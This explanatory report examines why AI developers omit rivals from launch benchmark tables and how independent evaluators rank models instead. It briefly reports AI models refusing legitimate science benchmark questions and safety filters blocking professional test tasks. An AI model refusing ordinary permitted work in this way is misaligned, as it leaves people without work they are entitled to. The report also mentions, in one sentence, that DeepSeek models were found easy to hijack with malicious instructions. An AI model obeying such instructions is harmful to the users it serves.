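| 51–75 | 76% | 34% |
| 76–116 | 67% | 64% |
| Unranked | 66% | 78% |

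The best schools were the least likely to show their position, although unravelling alone would have made them the most eager to. Only one of the eleven did (9%). With so few schools, the exact figure means little, but the gap between them and the schools ranked 26 to 50 is very large.

Cost can't explain the omission, since adding a line to a web page is practically free. Luca and Smith draw on a 2002 model by the economists Nick Feltovich, Rick Harbaugh and Ted To, in which buyers have some other information about sellers. A middling seller has to disclose so that buyers don't mistake it for a poor one. A top seller expects the buyers' other information to be favourable, so it can show confidence by staying silent, which economists call countersignalling.

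A simpler explanation is that applicants already know which schools are the best, so they would learn nothing new from a ranking. Luca and Smith doubt that this is sufficient, because earlier research found that rankings affect applications even at the top schools. But they found that well-known business schools disclosed their rankings less often. Among schools in the same rank group, those with twice as many mentions in the *New York Times* were about 3 percentage points less likely to disclose. Both explanations predict this, so the finding doesn't show which is right.

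Lower-ranked schools were selective, mentioning specialty rankings, such as the best part-time program or the best in a region, about twice as often as overall ones. Schools that ranked poorly or not at all relied on accreditation from AACSB, a business school association. Almost every school in the sample has this accreditation, so it is little help in judging which is better.

Luca and Smith found that 72% of schools that mentioned a ranking left out informative details, for example by writing "top 20" when the school was exactly twentieth, or by showing an old result without the current one. Applicants could have looked up the real position in a minute or two, but the schools evidently expected that many wouldn't. Research that Luca and Smith cite suggests they were right, since students respond more to information that is easy to see.

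### Who names whom in painkiller advertising

A ranking shows where a seller stands, but a launch table also names competitors, which makes it a form of comparative advertising. The best estimates of what such advertising does come from American television commercials for over-the-counter painkillers. Anderson, Ciliberto and colleagues (2015), in *Push-Me Pull-You*, used data on every commercial in the category from 2001 to 2005. One of them, Jura Liaukonyte, watched more than 4,000 of these ads and recorded which brands they compared themselves with. The researchers then matched the ads with spending and sales:

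| Brand | Market share | Share of ad budget spent on comparisons | Spent on naming others ($m) | Spent by others on naming it ($m) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tylenol | 30.5% | 19% | 78 | 328 |
| Advil | 24.2% | 66% | 182 | 43 |
| Aleve | 22.4% | 76% | 132 | 70 |
| Excedrin | 8.3% | 13% | 24 | 5 |
| Motrin | 7.7% | 40% | 38 | 0 |
| Bayer | 7.0% | 22% | 30 | 39 |

Tylenol, the market leader, was the target of 68% of all spending on comparative ads. Its two closest challengers, Advil and Aleve, spent most of their ad budgets on comparisons, while Tylenol mostly advertised itself. But the smallest brands made fewer comparisons than Advil and Aleve, and Tylenol spent more on them than any small brand did. So leaders can also use comparisons, and challengers can differ in how much they rely on them.

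Anderson and colleagues explain the pattern with a model in which a comparative ad raises the advertiser's image and lowers the target's. They estimate that a dollar spent on comparison improved the advertiser's image about as much as 62 to 77 cents spent on ordinary self-promotion, so the rest of the return had to come from hurting the target.

How much the advertiser gains from that depends on where customers go. The researchers measure this with a diversion ratio, the share of one brand's lost customers who switch to a particular other brand. In their model, the ratio also shows how much the advertiser can raise its price without losing sales when the target becomes a dollar less attractive. Advil can raise its price by about 15 cents when it does that much damage to Tylenol, but Tylenol, the leading brand, can raise its price by less than 3 cents when it does the same damage to Advil.

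In the same model, a larger brand has more reason to attack, other things being equal, because it earns the benefit on more sales. Tylenol's restraint therefore comes from its low diversion ratios, not its size. Anderson and colleagues inferred those ratios from the advertising, assuming that every brand spent its money optimally, so the ratios are less useful as independent evidence for why Tylenol held back.

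An extra dollar that Advil spent on attacking Tylenol cost Tylenol an estimated $1.91 in profit, while a dollar of Advil's self-promotion cost Tylenol less than 5 cents. Brands outside the dispute often gained. For example, a dollar that Aleve spent against Tylenol was worth 33 cents to Advil. In a simulated ban on comparative advertising, every brand's profits rose, while prices and market shares hardly changed. The researchers suspect that companies in most industries avoid naming each other because they recognize this mutual harm.

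Another reason for a leader to hold back, which their model doesn't include, is that naming a rival gives it publicity. Customers who see a little-known competitor in the leader's ad learn that they have an alternative, and may infer that the leader takes it seriously. A challenger gains from naming the leader, because the comparison makes their products look like they belong in the same class. Publicity probably mattered little for painkillers, because Advil and Tylenol were both household names. It could matter more for AI, where some people know only one chatbot.

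### Public scores and private ones

Painkiller companies paid for every comparison, but an AI company can add a column to a launch table at almost no cost. OpenAI's developer table for GPT-5 was already large, so rivals can't have been left out for lack of space. Testing a rival properly takes money and effort, and advertising law adds some risk, but on many benchmarks a company could quote the rival's published score.

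Where companies share benchmarks, leaving out rivals hides very little. Claude's score on SWE-bench Verified was already public when OpenAI announced GPT-5, so a programmer choosing between the two could find both numbers in a few minutes. The omission could still help OpenAI with readers who didn't look up Claude's score. It also spared OpenAI the awkwardness of showing a bar for Claude almost exactly as tall as the one for GPT-5.

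Leaving out rivals hides more on benchmarks that only one company uses, and most benchmarks in the 2025 announcements were of this kind. Readers often can't look up a rival's score on them because nobody has published one. Baack and colleagues add that companies probably run more benchmarks internally than they highlight. A company may therefore have tested a rival, lost and dropped the whole benchmark, or it may never have tested the rival. Skeptical readers can't tell which happened, and the calculation with p shows how much this protects a company with bad results.

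OpenAI may have left out some comparisons at the GPT-5 launch because it didn't know its rivals' scores. But at the GPT-5.2 launch, it showed rivals' scores to journalists and left them off its website. That choice fits much better with the explanation that companies omit comparisons because some readers are trusting. Reporters covering a launch would have asked about Gemini, whereas many visitors to the website wouldn't have noticed its absence.

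Countersignalling, or leaving out comparisons to seem too good for them, is a poorer explanation. OpenAI's silence in August 2025 looks a little like that of a top business school, but the company released GPT-5.2 under pressure from Gemini 3, which was a poor time for a show of confidence. Anthropic published both rivals' scores when Claude Fable 5 led by more than 20 points on SWE-Bench Pro, whereas a company that was countersignalling would have left them out.

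The painkiller pattern partly fits AI launches. In 2025 OpenAI had the best-known chatbot, so it had the most to lose by telling its customers about alternatives, and Anthropic behaved like a challenger when it named GPT-5.5 in 2026. But OpenAI then named Claude models when it launched GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra. Perhaps Claude had become so well known among business customers that naming it no longer told them about an alternative they hadn't heard of. The two companies clearly had no truce of the kind that would have raised profits in the painkiller market.

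Unravelling could also explain the change. Once Anthropic was publishing GPT scores next to its own, an OpenAI table without Claude would have looked more suspicious than before. OpenAI published its table showing Claude ahead of GPT-5.6 Sol a month after the Claude Fable 5 launch. The timing fits this explanation, but two launches are too little evidence to establish cause.

The Astra tables only partly match the prediction about narrow defeats. Three of Astra's five losses were narrow enough that, by the worked example, a company should be willing to print them. The other two exceeded the example's cut-off, but Claude's scores were already public, which the example doesn't account for. The 13 rows with no rivals are harder to judge. A reader following Grossman's logic would assume the worst about all of them, which would be unfair wherever OpenAI hadn't run the other models.

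### Customers who aren't comparing

The most innocent reason to leave out rivals is that many readers of a launch post already use the company's models. A company that has built its product on OpenAI's o3 wants to know whether to switch to GPT-5, what will improve and what might break. A table of OpenAI models tested in the same way is more useful for that decision than a mixture of scores from different companies. OpenAI's table for GPT-5 even showed where o3 was still ahead.

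This is a good reason to include older models but a weaker one to exclude competitors. One or two extra columns could have made the table useful to both groups, even if OpenAI had to leave some cells blank. The explanation is also hard to reconcile with OpenAI's claim to a new state of the art, which customers can't check using a table of only its own models.

Mistral's choice to compare Mistral 3 only with open-weight models is easier to defend. On Hacker News, the user bildung wrote that their employer, a medium-sized technology business, was looking into running models on its own hardware. They added that many European companies would not risk giving their data to OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. They also suspected that Mistral didn't want readers to associate it with the American companies.

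A less generous commenter in the discussion argued that a comparison with the best closed models would have been extremely unfavorable, and that Mistral had left it out deliberately. A defender of the company largely conceded this, but saw no reason for a press release to include a bad result against a model that the customer couldn't use. Another commenter pointed out that Mistral's large model cost about a tenth as much as Claude Sonnet 4.5.

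Both sides may well be right. A business school that advertises the best part-time program in its region helps people who want to study part-time nearby, and it also avoids a national ranking in which it would look worse. The diversion ratio gives a rough test of how much the wish to help customers can explain a company's choice of comparison. If most customers who decide against Mistral pick another open-weight model, Mistral has named its true competitors. If many of them go to OpenAI or Anthropic instead, it has left out the comparison they needed.

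These commenters were guessing without inside knowledge, as is anyone who infers a motive from a launch table. Baack and colleagues also relied on published documents for their view that the choice of benchmarks is market positioning. When companies do explain an omission, their reasons can be much narrower. OpenAI said it left two Claude models out of three science benchmarks because of refusals, a practical obstacle that can't explain why rivals are missing from the other ten rows.

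## What practical and legal obstacles stand in the way of testing rivals?

Besides running into refusals, a company testing a competitor's model may not know which settings suit the model, and its lawyers may worry about publishing the results. These are reasons to leave out a comparison that have nothing to do with hiding a weakness. But OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta all published rivals' scores in 2026 under much the same conditions, so an obstacle explains an omission only if other companies couldn't easily get around it.

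### Getting the best out of someone else's model

Developers know how to run their own model well, but for a rival's model they must rely on public documentation and trial and error. The Decoder's *AI benchmarks are broken and the industry keeps using them anyway* describes how the research institute Epoch AI measured the effect of different test setups. On SWE-bench Verified, changing the harness alone moved GPT-5's score by up to 11 percentage points and that of Kimi K2 Thinking, a Chinese open-weight model, by up to 15. Even on GPQA Diamond's science questions, one model's score ranged from 74% to 80% depending on configuration. Differences of that size could reverse many of the closer results in a launch table.

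Someone testing an open-weight model may also have to choose a company to host it. Epoch AI found that Z.ai's GLM-4.6 scored around 80% on GPQA Diamond through some hosts and below 40% through others. The problems included cut-off answers and lower token limits than the hosts advertised. Hosts also tended to serve newer models worse than established ones, so testing in the first days after a release is especially risky.

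Some model settings aren't available to outsiders. *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* (Forlini, 2026), an article in Fortune, tracks the changes OpenAI made to its Astra launch post. One change raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score on a cybersecurity test from 5.5% to 11.5%. OpenAI said it might reverse this change because the higher score came from a reasoning level that customers can't get. A competitor testing Sol could not have reproduced that score.

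These obstacles give a careful company good reason to hesitate to publish its own measurements of a rival. They are a weaker reason to leave the rival out, since the company can describe its test harness in a footnote or print the score the rival's maker reports.

### What a test run costs

Agentic benchmarks are expensive because the model may take hundreds of steps on one task, and the tester pays for every token. Artificial Analysis' average for Astra at its highest effort level, $6.24 per task, gives a rough idea of the bill. The average covers several kinds of benchmark, so a purely agentic one may well cost more. If each rival costs as much to run as Astra:

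| Test run | One model | Five rivals |
|---|---|---|
| 66 tasks, three attempts each (the size of Terminal-Bench 4.0) | $1,236 | $6,178 |
| 500 tasks, one attempt each (the size of SWE-bench Verified) | $3,120 | $15,600 |
| 500 tasks, 15 attempts each (as Meta ran SWE-bench Verified) | $46,800 | $234,000 |

Even if all 40 benchmarks in the Astra tables had 500 tasks, testing five rivals once on each would cost about $624,000. A company that trains frontier models can afford that, so cost explains very little of why big launches leave rivals out. But it could easily deter a university group or a small start-up from running the tests.

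Staff time may be the tighter limit for a large company. Someone has to connect each rival model to the harness, find out why runs fail and repeat them. According to The Decoder, replicating known results is one of the main reasons independent evaluations of open models take so long.

### Rivals that are too new or out of reach

Companies have little time to test rivals' models just before a launch because they are often still retesting their own. Competing models also often come out within days of each other, as Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 and OpenAI's Astra did. Vincent Sunn Chen, who leads benchmark research at the data company Snorkel AI, told Forlini that a model's version, harness and grading are typically still changing in the last days before a launch. OpenAI's ARC-AGI-3 score for Astra rose from 98.6% in the draft it sent to journalists to 99.99% in the published post.

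Timing is therefore a good explanation for Muse Spark's absence from the Astra tables. It doesn't explain well why a table would include no rivals at all, because a company can compare its model with a competitor's previous one, as OpenAI sometimes did with Claude.

A developer's location can also prevent testing. Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* allow customers to use its models only in the countries and regions it supports. A developer elsewhere can't properly test Claude, but it can still quote published scores.

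### Copying the scores instead

Forlini reports that OpenAI, too, usually takes rivals' results from published leaderboards instead of running the tests itself. This costs almost nothing and avoids arguments about whether OpenAI tested Claude properly.

Taking rivals' scores from leaderboards also explains some of the blank cells in comparison tables, because no leaderboard has a Claude score for a test OpenAI has just written. But OpenAI has included Claude in some of its internal benchmarks, so it can fill such cells when it chooses to.

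Copying scores doesn't make them comparable. The ARC Prize Foundation, which created ARC-AGI-3, measured Astra at 99.9% with an especially powerful harness and at 63% with the benchmark's standard one. OpenAI's table listed the higher score beside 30.2% for Claude Opus 5. If the Opus 5 score came from the standard harness, the difference in harness would account for 37 points of Astra's 70-point lead.

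Rivals' scores can also change after publication. On the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems, OpenAI first reported 87.8% for Claude Fable 5.1, then 78%, then 83%. These percentages, along with those for Astra and Sol, fit a test of 41 problems. If so, Fable's score went from 36 problems to 32 and then to 34, while Astra's stayed at 40. Astra remained ahead, but its lead grew from four problems to eight before falling to six.

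The changes didn't all favor OpenAI. On HealthBench Professional, Fable 5.1 gained 1.5 points and Opus 5 gained 1.9. OpenAI told Forlini that most evaluations vary by a few points and that it had made fixes so users could compare models meaningfully. Her article still opens with Astra's numbers improving while Anthropic's got worse. A company that publishes rivals' scores risks looking unfair, even if its mistakes are innocent. Leaving rivals out would have spared OpenAI only part of the criticism, because Forlini also found that Astra's own hallucination rate had changed from 4.2% to 2% and back.

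### Comparative advertising law in Europe

A launch post that promotes a product is very likely advertising in the legal sense. The European Union's *Directive 2006/114/EC* (2006) permits comparisons with competitors if they meet all of eight conditions. Among other things, a comparison must not mislead or denigrate, and it must cover products that meet the same needs. It must also be objective and use features that are "material, relevant, verifiable and representative".

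A table of public benchmarks with clear footnotes should be able to meet these conditions. Private tests look riskier. Anthropic could argue, for instance, that OpenAI's comparison with Claude on private design tasks isn't verifiable. A table that shows only the benchmarks the advertiser won might also not count as representative, though a national court would have to decide that.

If a competitor complains, the court or authority can demand evidence at short notice and treat the claim as inaccurate if the company doesn't produce enough. The court or authority can also order the company to withdraw the advertisement, or block it before publication, without proof that anyone lost money or that the company was careless. Reprinting someone else's test doesn't remove the risk, because the usual rules on copyright and liability still apply.

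These rules give a company some reason to show only its own models. But under the directive, advertising is comparative even if it identifies a competitor only by implication. Because there are so few companies at the frontier, a claim to have the world's most intelligent model could arguably identify competitors in this way. A company that makes such a claim may therefore gain little legal protection by leaving rivals' results out.

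### False advertising claims in the United States

In the United States, a company can sue a competitor under the Lanham Act, the federal trademark law, over false or misleading statements of fact in its advertising. The company has to show that the statement deceives or tends to deceive buyers, matters to their decisions, and is likely to harm the company. If the statement is literally true but misleading, courts usually want evidence of how buyers understood it, such as a survey. Lawsuits over launch tables would often face this difficulty, because a comparison can mislead even when every number in it is accurate.

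A cheaper route is the National Advertising Division (NAD), the advertising industry's self-regulatory body. Venable's *Advertising Law Tool Kit* (2026) describes it as a voluntary system in which companies challenge each other's claims and the NAD decides whether those claims are truthful and supported by evidence. If an advertiser refuses to take part or comply, BBB National Programs, which runs the NAD, refers the case to the Federal Trade Commission.

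Good tests help a company defend its comparisons when a rival challenges them. Crowell & Moring's *Advertisers in the Ring* describes a 2015 dispute in which GlaxoSmithKline challenged Procter & Gamble's advertising for Crest strips for sensitive teeth. Procter & Gamble's explicit comparisons survived because strong studies supported them, but its implied claims failed because they went beyond what the studies showed.

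As in Europe, leaving out competitors' names isn't a reliable defense. *Stay ADvised* (2026), a newsletter from the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, warns that people may assume a comparison with unnamed competitors refers to the obvious market leader. Launch posts also typically put boasts beside measurable results, which the newsletter says can turn ordinary boasting into an objective claim of superiority.

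The NAD has made AI a priority, but its known cases are about other kinds of claim. According to National Law Review's *NAD Signals Increased Scrutiny of AI Advertising Claims* (2026), only one of the NAD's 2025 decisions directly examined the technical support for calling a product "AI-powered". Kelley Drye's *NAD Examines AI Claims* covers such a decision, about a baby monitor. Mon's *AI Is Amazing. Your Ads About It Still Have to Be True* concludes from a case about Apple's advertising that advertisers should distinguish available features from those still to come.

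There seems to be no published NAD decision or Lanham Act judgment on a model developer's benchmark scores. One likely reason is that a newer model would replace the disputed one before the case ended. Another is that a company whose own launch tables mix methods and include copied scores might not want a judge to examine such tables closely. The legal risk exists in principle, but so far it has evidently not stopped the largest companies from naming each other.

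### Contracts that forbid publishing results

Database companies used their licenses to prevent comparisons more directly. *DB Test Pioneer Makes History* (Dyck, 2002) recounts that David DeWitt, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin, was working on one of the first parallel database systems in 1982. He published tests that showed the strengths and weaknesses of several products, including Oracle's. Oracle responded with a license term that forbade anyone to publish benchmarks of its databases. Most of its competitors adopted the same term, which became known as the DeWitt clause.

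Databricks' *Eliminating the DeWitt Clause for Database Benchmarking* (2021) blames the clause for research papers that compare anonymous systems under names like "DBMS-X", and for the absence of many benchmarks altogether. Databricks replaced its own DeWitt clause with a reciprocal rule. According to Cube's *DeWitt Clause, or Can You Benchmark a Database*, anyone who publishes benchmarks of Databricks' product allows Databricks to do the same to theirs. Amazon's cloud business has a similar term, quoted by Small Datum (2020), that lets Amazon test a customer's products and publish the results "irrespective of any restrictions" in the customer's own terms.

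AI companies have mostly not copied the ban. Neither OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026) nor Anthropic's commercial terms contain a clause on benchmarking, and under Anthropic's terms customers own the model's answers. But Anthropic forbids customers to use its services to build a competing product, and a 2025 version of OpenAI's services agreement forbids them to develop competing models with its output. Benchmarking a rival's model for a launch table doesn't obviously break either rule, although it comes closer if researchers also use the rival's answers to decide what to train next.

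The exception was xAI, the maker of Grok. Its *Terms of Service* (2026) for businesses, dated May, forbade customers to use tools to "benchmark any Services", and xAI had a nearly identical ban in December 2024. The ban follows a list of security offenses such as scanning and penetrating the service, so xAI may not have meant it to cover coding or mathematics tests, but taken literally it would.

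The company, now called SpaceX Super Intelligence, has since removed that sentence. But SpaceXSI's October *Terms of Service* (2026) treat "performance information relating to the Services" as confidential and forbid customers to use the company's name without written approval. A competitor that signed up as a customer might therefore need permission to publish a Grok score it had measured itself. The competitor could argue that customers own Grok's answers and that the confidentiality rule exempts information customers develop independently, so it is unclear whether permission is required.

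Contract terms could make a company wary of testing Grok, but they can't explain why a table leaves out Claude or GPT. They also don't normally stop a company that never signed up from quoting the scores Grok's maker has published.

### The same obstacles a year apart

OpenAI left rivals out of its table for the GPT-5 launch in August 2025 but included them in most rows of its tables for the Astra launch in September 2026, even though it faced most of these difficulties at both launches. The European rules had applied since 2007, and testing had probably become harder as benchmarks moved to longer tasks. Practical obstacles therefore can't explain why the 2025 table had no rivals, though they help to explain which cells were still blank in 2026.

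These obstacles explain the GPT-5.2 launch even less well, because OpenAI already had rivals' scores and showed them to journalists. Its lawyers may have been more comfortable sharing the scores in a briefing than publishing them online, but they presumably approved the Astra tables nine months later. When an obstacle does prevent a fair test, a company can leave the cell blank and explain why, as OpenAI did for the Claude models that refused its science questions.

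## How do independent evaluators test and rank models?

An independent evaluator can supply the comparisons missing from launch tables by running every company's model itself. In July 2026, OpenAI, Meta, the Chinese company Moonshot AI and the maker of Grok all launched models within eight days. Artificial Analysis' *Four frontier launches in eight days* (2026) scores them on one scale: OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at 59, Moonshot's Kimi K3 at 57, Grok 4.5 at 54 and Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 at 51. Readers with only the launch posts would have had to work out that order from four sets of tables.

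To build such a scale, an evaluator has to decide which tests to run and how to combine the results. Artificial Analysis takes a weighted average of nine benchmarks. Epoch AI uses a statistical model that can compare AI models even if they were tested on different benchmarks. Other evaluators focus on professional work or security. Because of these choices, evaluators ranked different models first in the autumn of 2026.

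### Artificial Analysis: nine benchmarks with fixed weights

Version 5 of the Intelligence Index came out on October 27, 2026. Artificial Analysis gives a quarter of the weight to each of four categories:

| Category | Benchmark | Task | Tasks × runs | Weight | Private |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge work | AA-Briefcase | Office projects that end in finished files | 91 × 1 | 15% | Yes |
| | AutomationBench-AA | Automating work across business software | 657 × 1 | 5% | Yes |
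| | GDP.pdf | Answering questions about long PDFs | 100 × 5 | 5% | No |
| Coding | FrontierCode 2.0 | Changing code in open-source projects | 132 × 3 | 15% | Yes |
| | Terminal-Bench 4.0 | Command-line tasks | 66 × 3 | 10% | No |
| Science | Terminal-Bench-Science | Research tasks on the command line | 70 × 3 | 15% | No |
| | CritPt v2, hard subset | Research-level physics problems | 40 × 5 | 10% | Yes |
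| General | AA-Omniscience | Factual questions | 3,000 × 1 | 15% | Yes |
| | HLE-Diamond | Very hard academic questions | 1,000 × 1 | 10% | No |

A private benchmark is one whose questions or answers outsiders can't see, so a company can't train its model on them, deliberately or by accident. Private benchmarks now carry 60% of the weight.

Most of the scores are percentages of tasks completed, except on two benchmarks. AA-Briefcase uses Elo ratings, a system borrowed from chess in which a model's rating rises when its work beats another model's. AA-Omniscience has two parts, with accuracy counting for 10% of the index and the other 5% rewarding models for declining to answer instead of guessing.

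When OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November, Artificial Analysis found that the model guessed 59% of the time when it didn't know the answer, so it earned about 2 of the 5 points available in that last 5% of the index. If it had never guessed but got the same questions right, its index score would have been almost 3 points higher.

Claude Opus 5.5 led the index when version 5 came out, with a score of 58. Artificial Analysis (2026) published its results on four benchmarks that carry half of the weight, so it is possible to see how the total comes about:

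| Benchmark | Opus 5.5's score | Weight | Points in the index |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierCode 2.0 | 46 | 15% | 6.90 |
| Terminal-Bench-Science | 59 | 15% | 8.85 |
| HLE-Diamond | 68 | 10% | 6.80 |
| CritPt v2, hard subset | 61 | 10% | 6.10 |
| Four benchmarks together | | 50% | 28.65 |
| Remaining five benchmarks | 58.7 on average | 50% | 29.35 |
| Index | | 100% | 58.00 |

The figures for the remaining five follow by subtraction, and rounding could shift them slightly.

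The weights give some questions a lot of influence. One CritPt problem is worth a quarter of a point in the index, as much as 25 HLE-Diamond questions. If the tasks are treated as a sample from a larger pool, the standard error of Opus 5.5's index score is about 1.5 points, not counting any error from AA-Briefcase. Most of that comes from the coding and science benchmarks, which have only 40 to 132 tasks each. If two models had independent errors of that size, they would need to be about 4 points apart to be clearly different. The gap needed is somewhat smaller because the models answer the same questions. Opus 5.5's one-point lead over GPT-6 Astra was therefore close to a tie, but its eight-point lead over Google's Gemini 4 Argon was a clear difference.

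Artificial Analysis runs FrontierCode and CritPt in its own harness, Stirrup, so no company can use its own tools on those tests. It can't remove the effect of reasoning effort in the same way. Opus 5.5 scored 35 at its lowest effort level, at $0.98 per task, and 58 at its highest, at $10.04 per task.

Claude Fable 5.2, which Anthropic released in November, scored 65, the best result so far. O'Shei (2026), in *Fable 5.2 tops the benchmark but runs at batch speed*, reports that it took an average of 45 minutes and $26.54 per task. He thinks a model this slow and expensive suits overnight work better than tasks a person has to wait for. GPT-6.2 Sol, OpenAI's cheaper November model, scored 57, matching the older GPT-6 Astra at about 15% of the cost.

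Artificial Analysis changes its index often. In early September, Artificial Analysis (2026) dropped GPQA Diamond because the best models had nearly reached the maximum score, and it added AA-Briefcase and GDP.pdf. It announced the next version, 4.3, as an early part of version 5. Version 4.3 used a harder Terminal-Bench and replaced a banking test with AutomationBench. Version 5 followed before the end of October. Scores from July, September and November therefore come from different sets of tests.

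### Epoch AI: comparing models that took different tests

Artificial Analysis can only rank models it has run on all nine benchmarks. Across the industry, most combinations of model and benchmark have no score, because old models were never run on the new tests and companies report scores on different benchmarks. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) introduced a method for filling these gaps. Epoch AI uses this method for its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI).

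The method gives each model a capability, C. Each benchmark has a difficulty, D, and a slope, α. These predict the model's score:

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D))).

On a graph, this is an S-shaped curve. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. Much weaker models score close to 0% and much stronger ones close to 100%, so the benchmark can't separate models at either end. The slope determines how quickly scores rise in between.

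The researchers started with 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible model-benchmark pairs. They then used a computer to search for the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that together best reproduced all the known scores. Adding 10 to every capability and every difficulty would not change the predictions, so Epoch AI fixes the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

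A small example shows how this can rank two models that share no benchmark. WeirdML is a set of unusual machine-learning tasks, and ARC-AGI is a set of visual puzzles. Suppose reference models X and Y have taken both tests, model A has taken only WeirdML and model B only ARC-AGI:

| Model | WeirdML | ARC-AGI | Capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 39% | 25% | 140 (fixed) |
| Y | 59% | 72% | 150 (fixed) |
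| A | 60% | – | 150.5 |
| B | – | 65% | 148.3 |

X and Y took both tests, so their scores link the two. A 10-point increase in capability raises the WeirdML score by 20 percentage points and the ARC-AGI score by 47, so ARC-AGI has the steeper slope. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives both benchmarks a difficulty of 145.4, with slopes of 0.08 for WeirdML and 0.21 for ARC-AGI, and the scores for X and Y match these curves.

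Turning the formula around gives a model's capability from its score p:

C = D + ln(p / (1 − p)) / α.

For A, that is 145.4 + 0.405/0.08, or about 150.5. For B, it is 145.4 + 0.619/0.21, or about 148.3. A ranks higher although its score is 5 points lower, because going from 50% to 60% on WeirdML takes a larger gain in capability than going from 50% to 65% on ARC-AGI.

One score per model is too little evidence to rely on this result. If each score could easily be off by 5 points, A's capability could be off by about 2.6 and B's by about 1. The combined error would then be 2.8, more than the 2.2 gap between them. Epoch AI therefore includes a model only if it has at least four scores between 10% and 90%.

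Epoch AI has since changed how it fits the curves. Barry (2026), in *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model*, says the new method gives better-justified estimates of uncertainty. It produces a range of plausible capabilities for each model instead of a single best fit, and Epoch AI reports the average with an interval that should contain the true value 90% of the time. The method also allows some benchmarks to be noisier than others and assumes less noise near 0% and 100%. If a benchmark's scores typically miss the curve by 10 points where the expected score is 50%, they should miss by about 6 points where it is 90%.

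The method's boldest assumption is that one number can describe a model's capability. Ho and colleagues admit that this isn't true and say they chose it for simplicity, but the number is still a reasonably good summary. They compared it with separate measurements of the longest tasks each model can complete, with length measured by how long the task takes a human. The capability number explained 85% of the variation in those measurements (on a logarithmic scale), while the individual benchmarks with enough data explained a median of 62%.

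But companies also specialize. Ho and colleagues found that Claude models did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a coding test, and worse on a test of identifying where photographs were taken, while Gemini models did better than predicted on the photograph test. Epoch AI now publishes separate scores for mathematics, software engineering and cybersecurity. The general index contains hardly any security benchmarks, so the cybersecurity version adds 34, according to Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI*.

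The ECI partly shares a weakness of launch tables, because some of its scores come from the companies themselves. Epoch AI acknowledges that companies may have picked the flattering ones. To reduce this bias, it runs several benchmarks itself and collects scores from independent leaderboards, which publish bad results along with good ones. Because Epoch AI fits all the data together, a model's ECI can change when new results come in for other models, even if nobody has retested that model.

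### Tests built around professional work

A model that ranks first may still not be good enough for a particular job. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, gave six models tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None of them, including the two models at the top of Epoch AI's index, met the standard the institute expects of its employees.

Vals AI specializes in professional tasks, in fields such as finance, software and healthcare. It runs all of its evaluations itself and writes many of the benchmarks. Vals AI's *AI Benchmarks for Real-World Tasks* lists these leaders on its main index for October 6, 2026, with the average cost of a test:

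| Model | Vals Index | Cost per test |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 68.90% | $15.68 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 67.04% | $21.34 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 66.97% | $32.14 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 65.83% | $28.71 |

GPT-6 Astra scored 63.13%. Argon was the best and cheapest of the top four, and Anthropic's mid-priced Sonnet was level with its more expensive Opus. Buyers of models for office work could save a lot of money with this information, but neither company has much reason to put it in a launch post.

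SemiAnalysis, a research firm that covers chips and AI, launched a much harder test called GDPx on November 1. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) describe 206 tasks that 14 specialized suppliers helped write. They argue that earlier benchmarks covered occupations based on their share of the economy, although most ordinary work doesn't need the most expensive models. They instead chose 11 fields where they expect frontier models to matter most, including chip design, biology, law and quantitative trading.

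The best model on the first day, Opus 5.5, scored just 12%. By November 26, GPT-6.2 Astra had reached 19.3% and Fable 5.2 was at 16.4%. The best model from any other company was Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, in fifth place with 10.9%. Gemini 4 Neon, which some people on social media were calling the best model in the world, came sixth with 10.1%.

Kan and colleagues conclude that OpenAI is the "current king of GDPx", but its lead over Fable is equivalent to only about six of the 206 tasks. If the two models' results differed on 30 tasks, for example, a lead of six would be only 1.1 standard errors. The gap between Carbon and Neon is equivalent to less than two tasks. Astra and Fable both lead the Gemini models by enough to make the difference fairly convincing.

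Kan and colleagues also had to decide how to score tasks that a model's safety filters block. Their main leaderboard counts a blocked task as a failure, which lowers the scores of Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra. A second leaderboard leaves out cybersecurity, biology and alignment, where the filters sometimes block tasks, and gives partial credit in law and finance. They consider both defensible. The main leaderboard is probably more useful to a biologist who needs the work done, while the second is better for someone who wants to know how capable the models are.

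### Government testers

Two governments also test frontier models, mainly for security reasons. In September 2025, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, published a comparison of Chinese models from DeepSeek with American models from OpenAI and Anthropic on 19 benchmarks. The American models performed better overall, with the clearest leads in software engineering and cybersecurity.

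CAISI also tested qualities that Artificial Analysis leaves out of its index, and found that DeepSeek's models were much easier to hijack with malicious instructions and more likely to repeat the Chinese government's account of disputed events. A company choosing a model to read its email might care more about the hijacking result than about a few points on a coding benchmark.

The UK AI Security Institute reports on particular dangerous abilities, such as breaking into simulated computer networks, and on how well models' safeguards resist attack. It doesn't publish a general ranking. Its results can show that a new model is more dangerous than the previous one, but they are little help to a buyer who wants to know which model writes better reports.

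### Mistral Large 4 and Kimi K3.1 Pro

When Mistral launched its previous flagship in December 2025, it compared the model only with two Chinese open-weight rivals. Outside testers compared its successor, Mistral Large 4, with a much wider range of models. *Mistral’s new Large 4 trails some Chinese open models in independent tests* (Downing, 2026) reported on October 9 that Artificial Analysis had given it a score of 38, the highest for any model from outside the United States and China. Open models from Xiaomi, Z.ai, Moonshot and DeepSeek scored higher.

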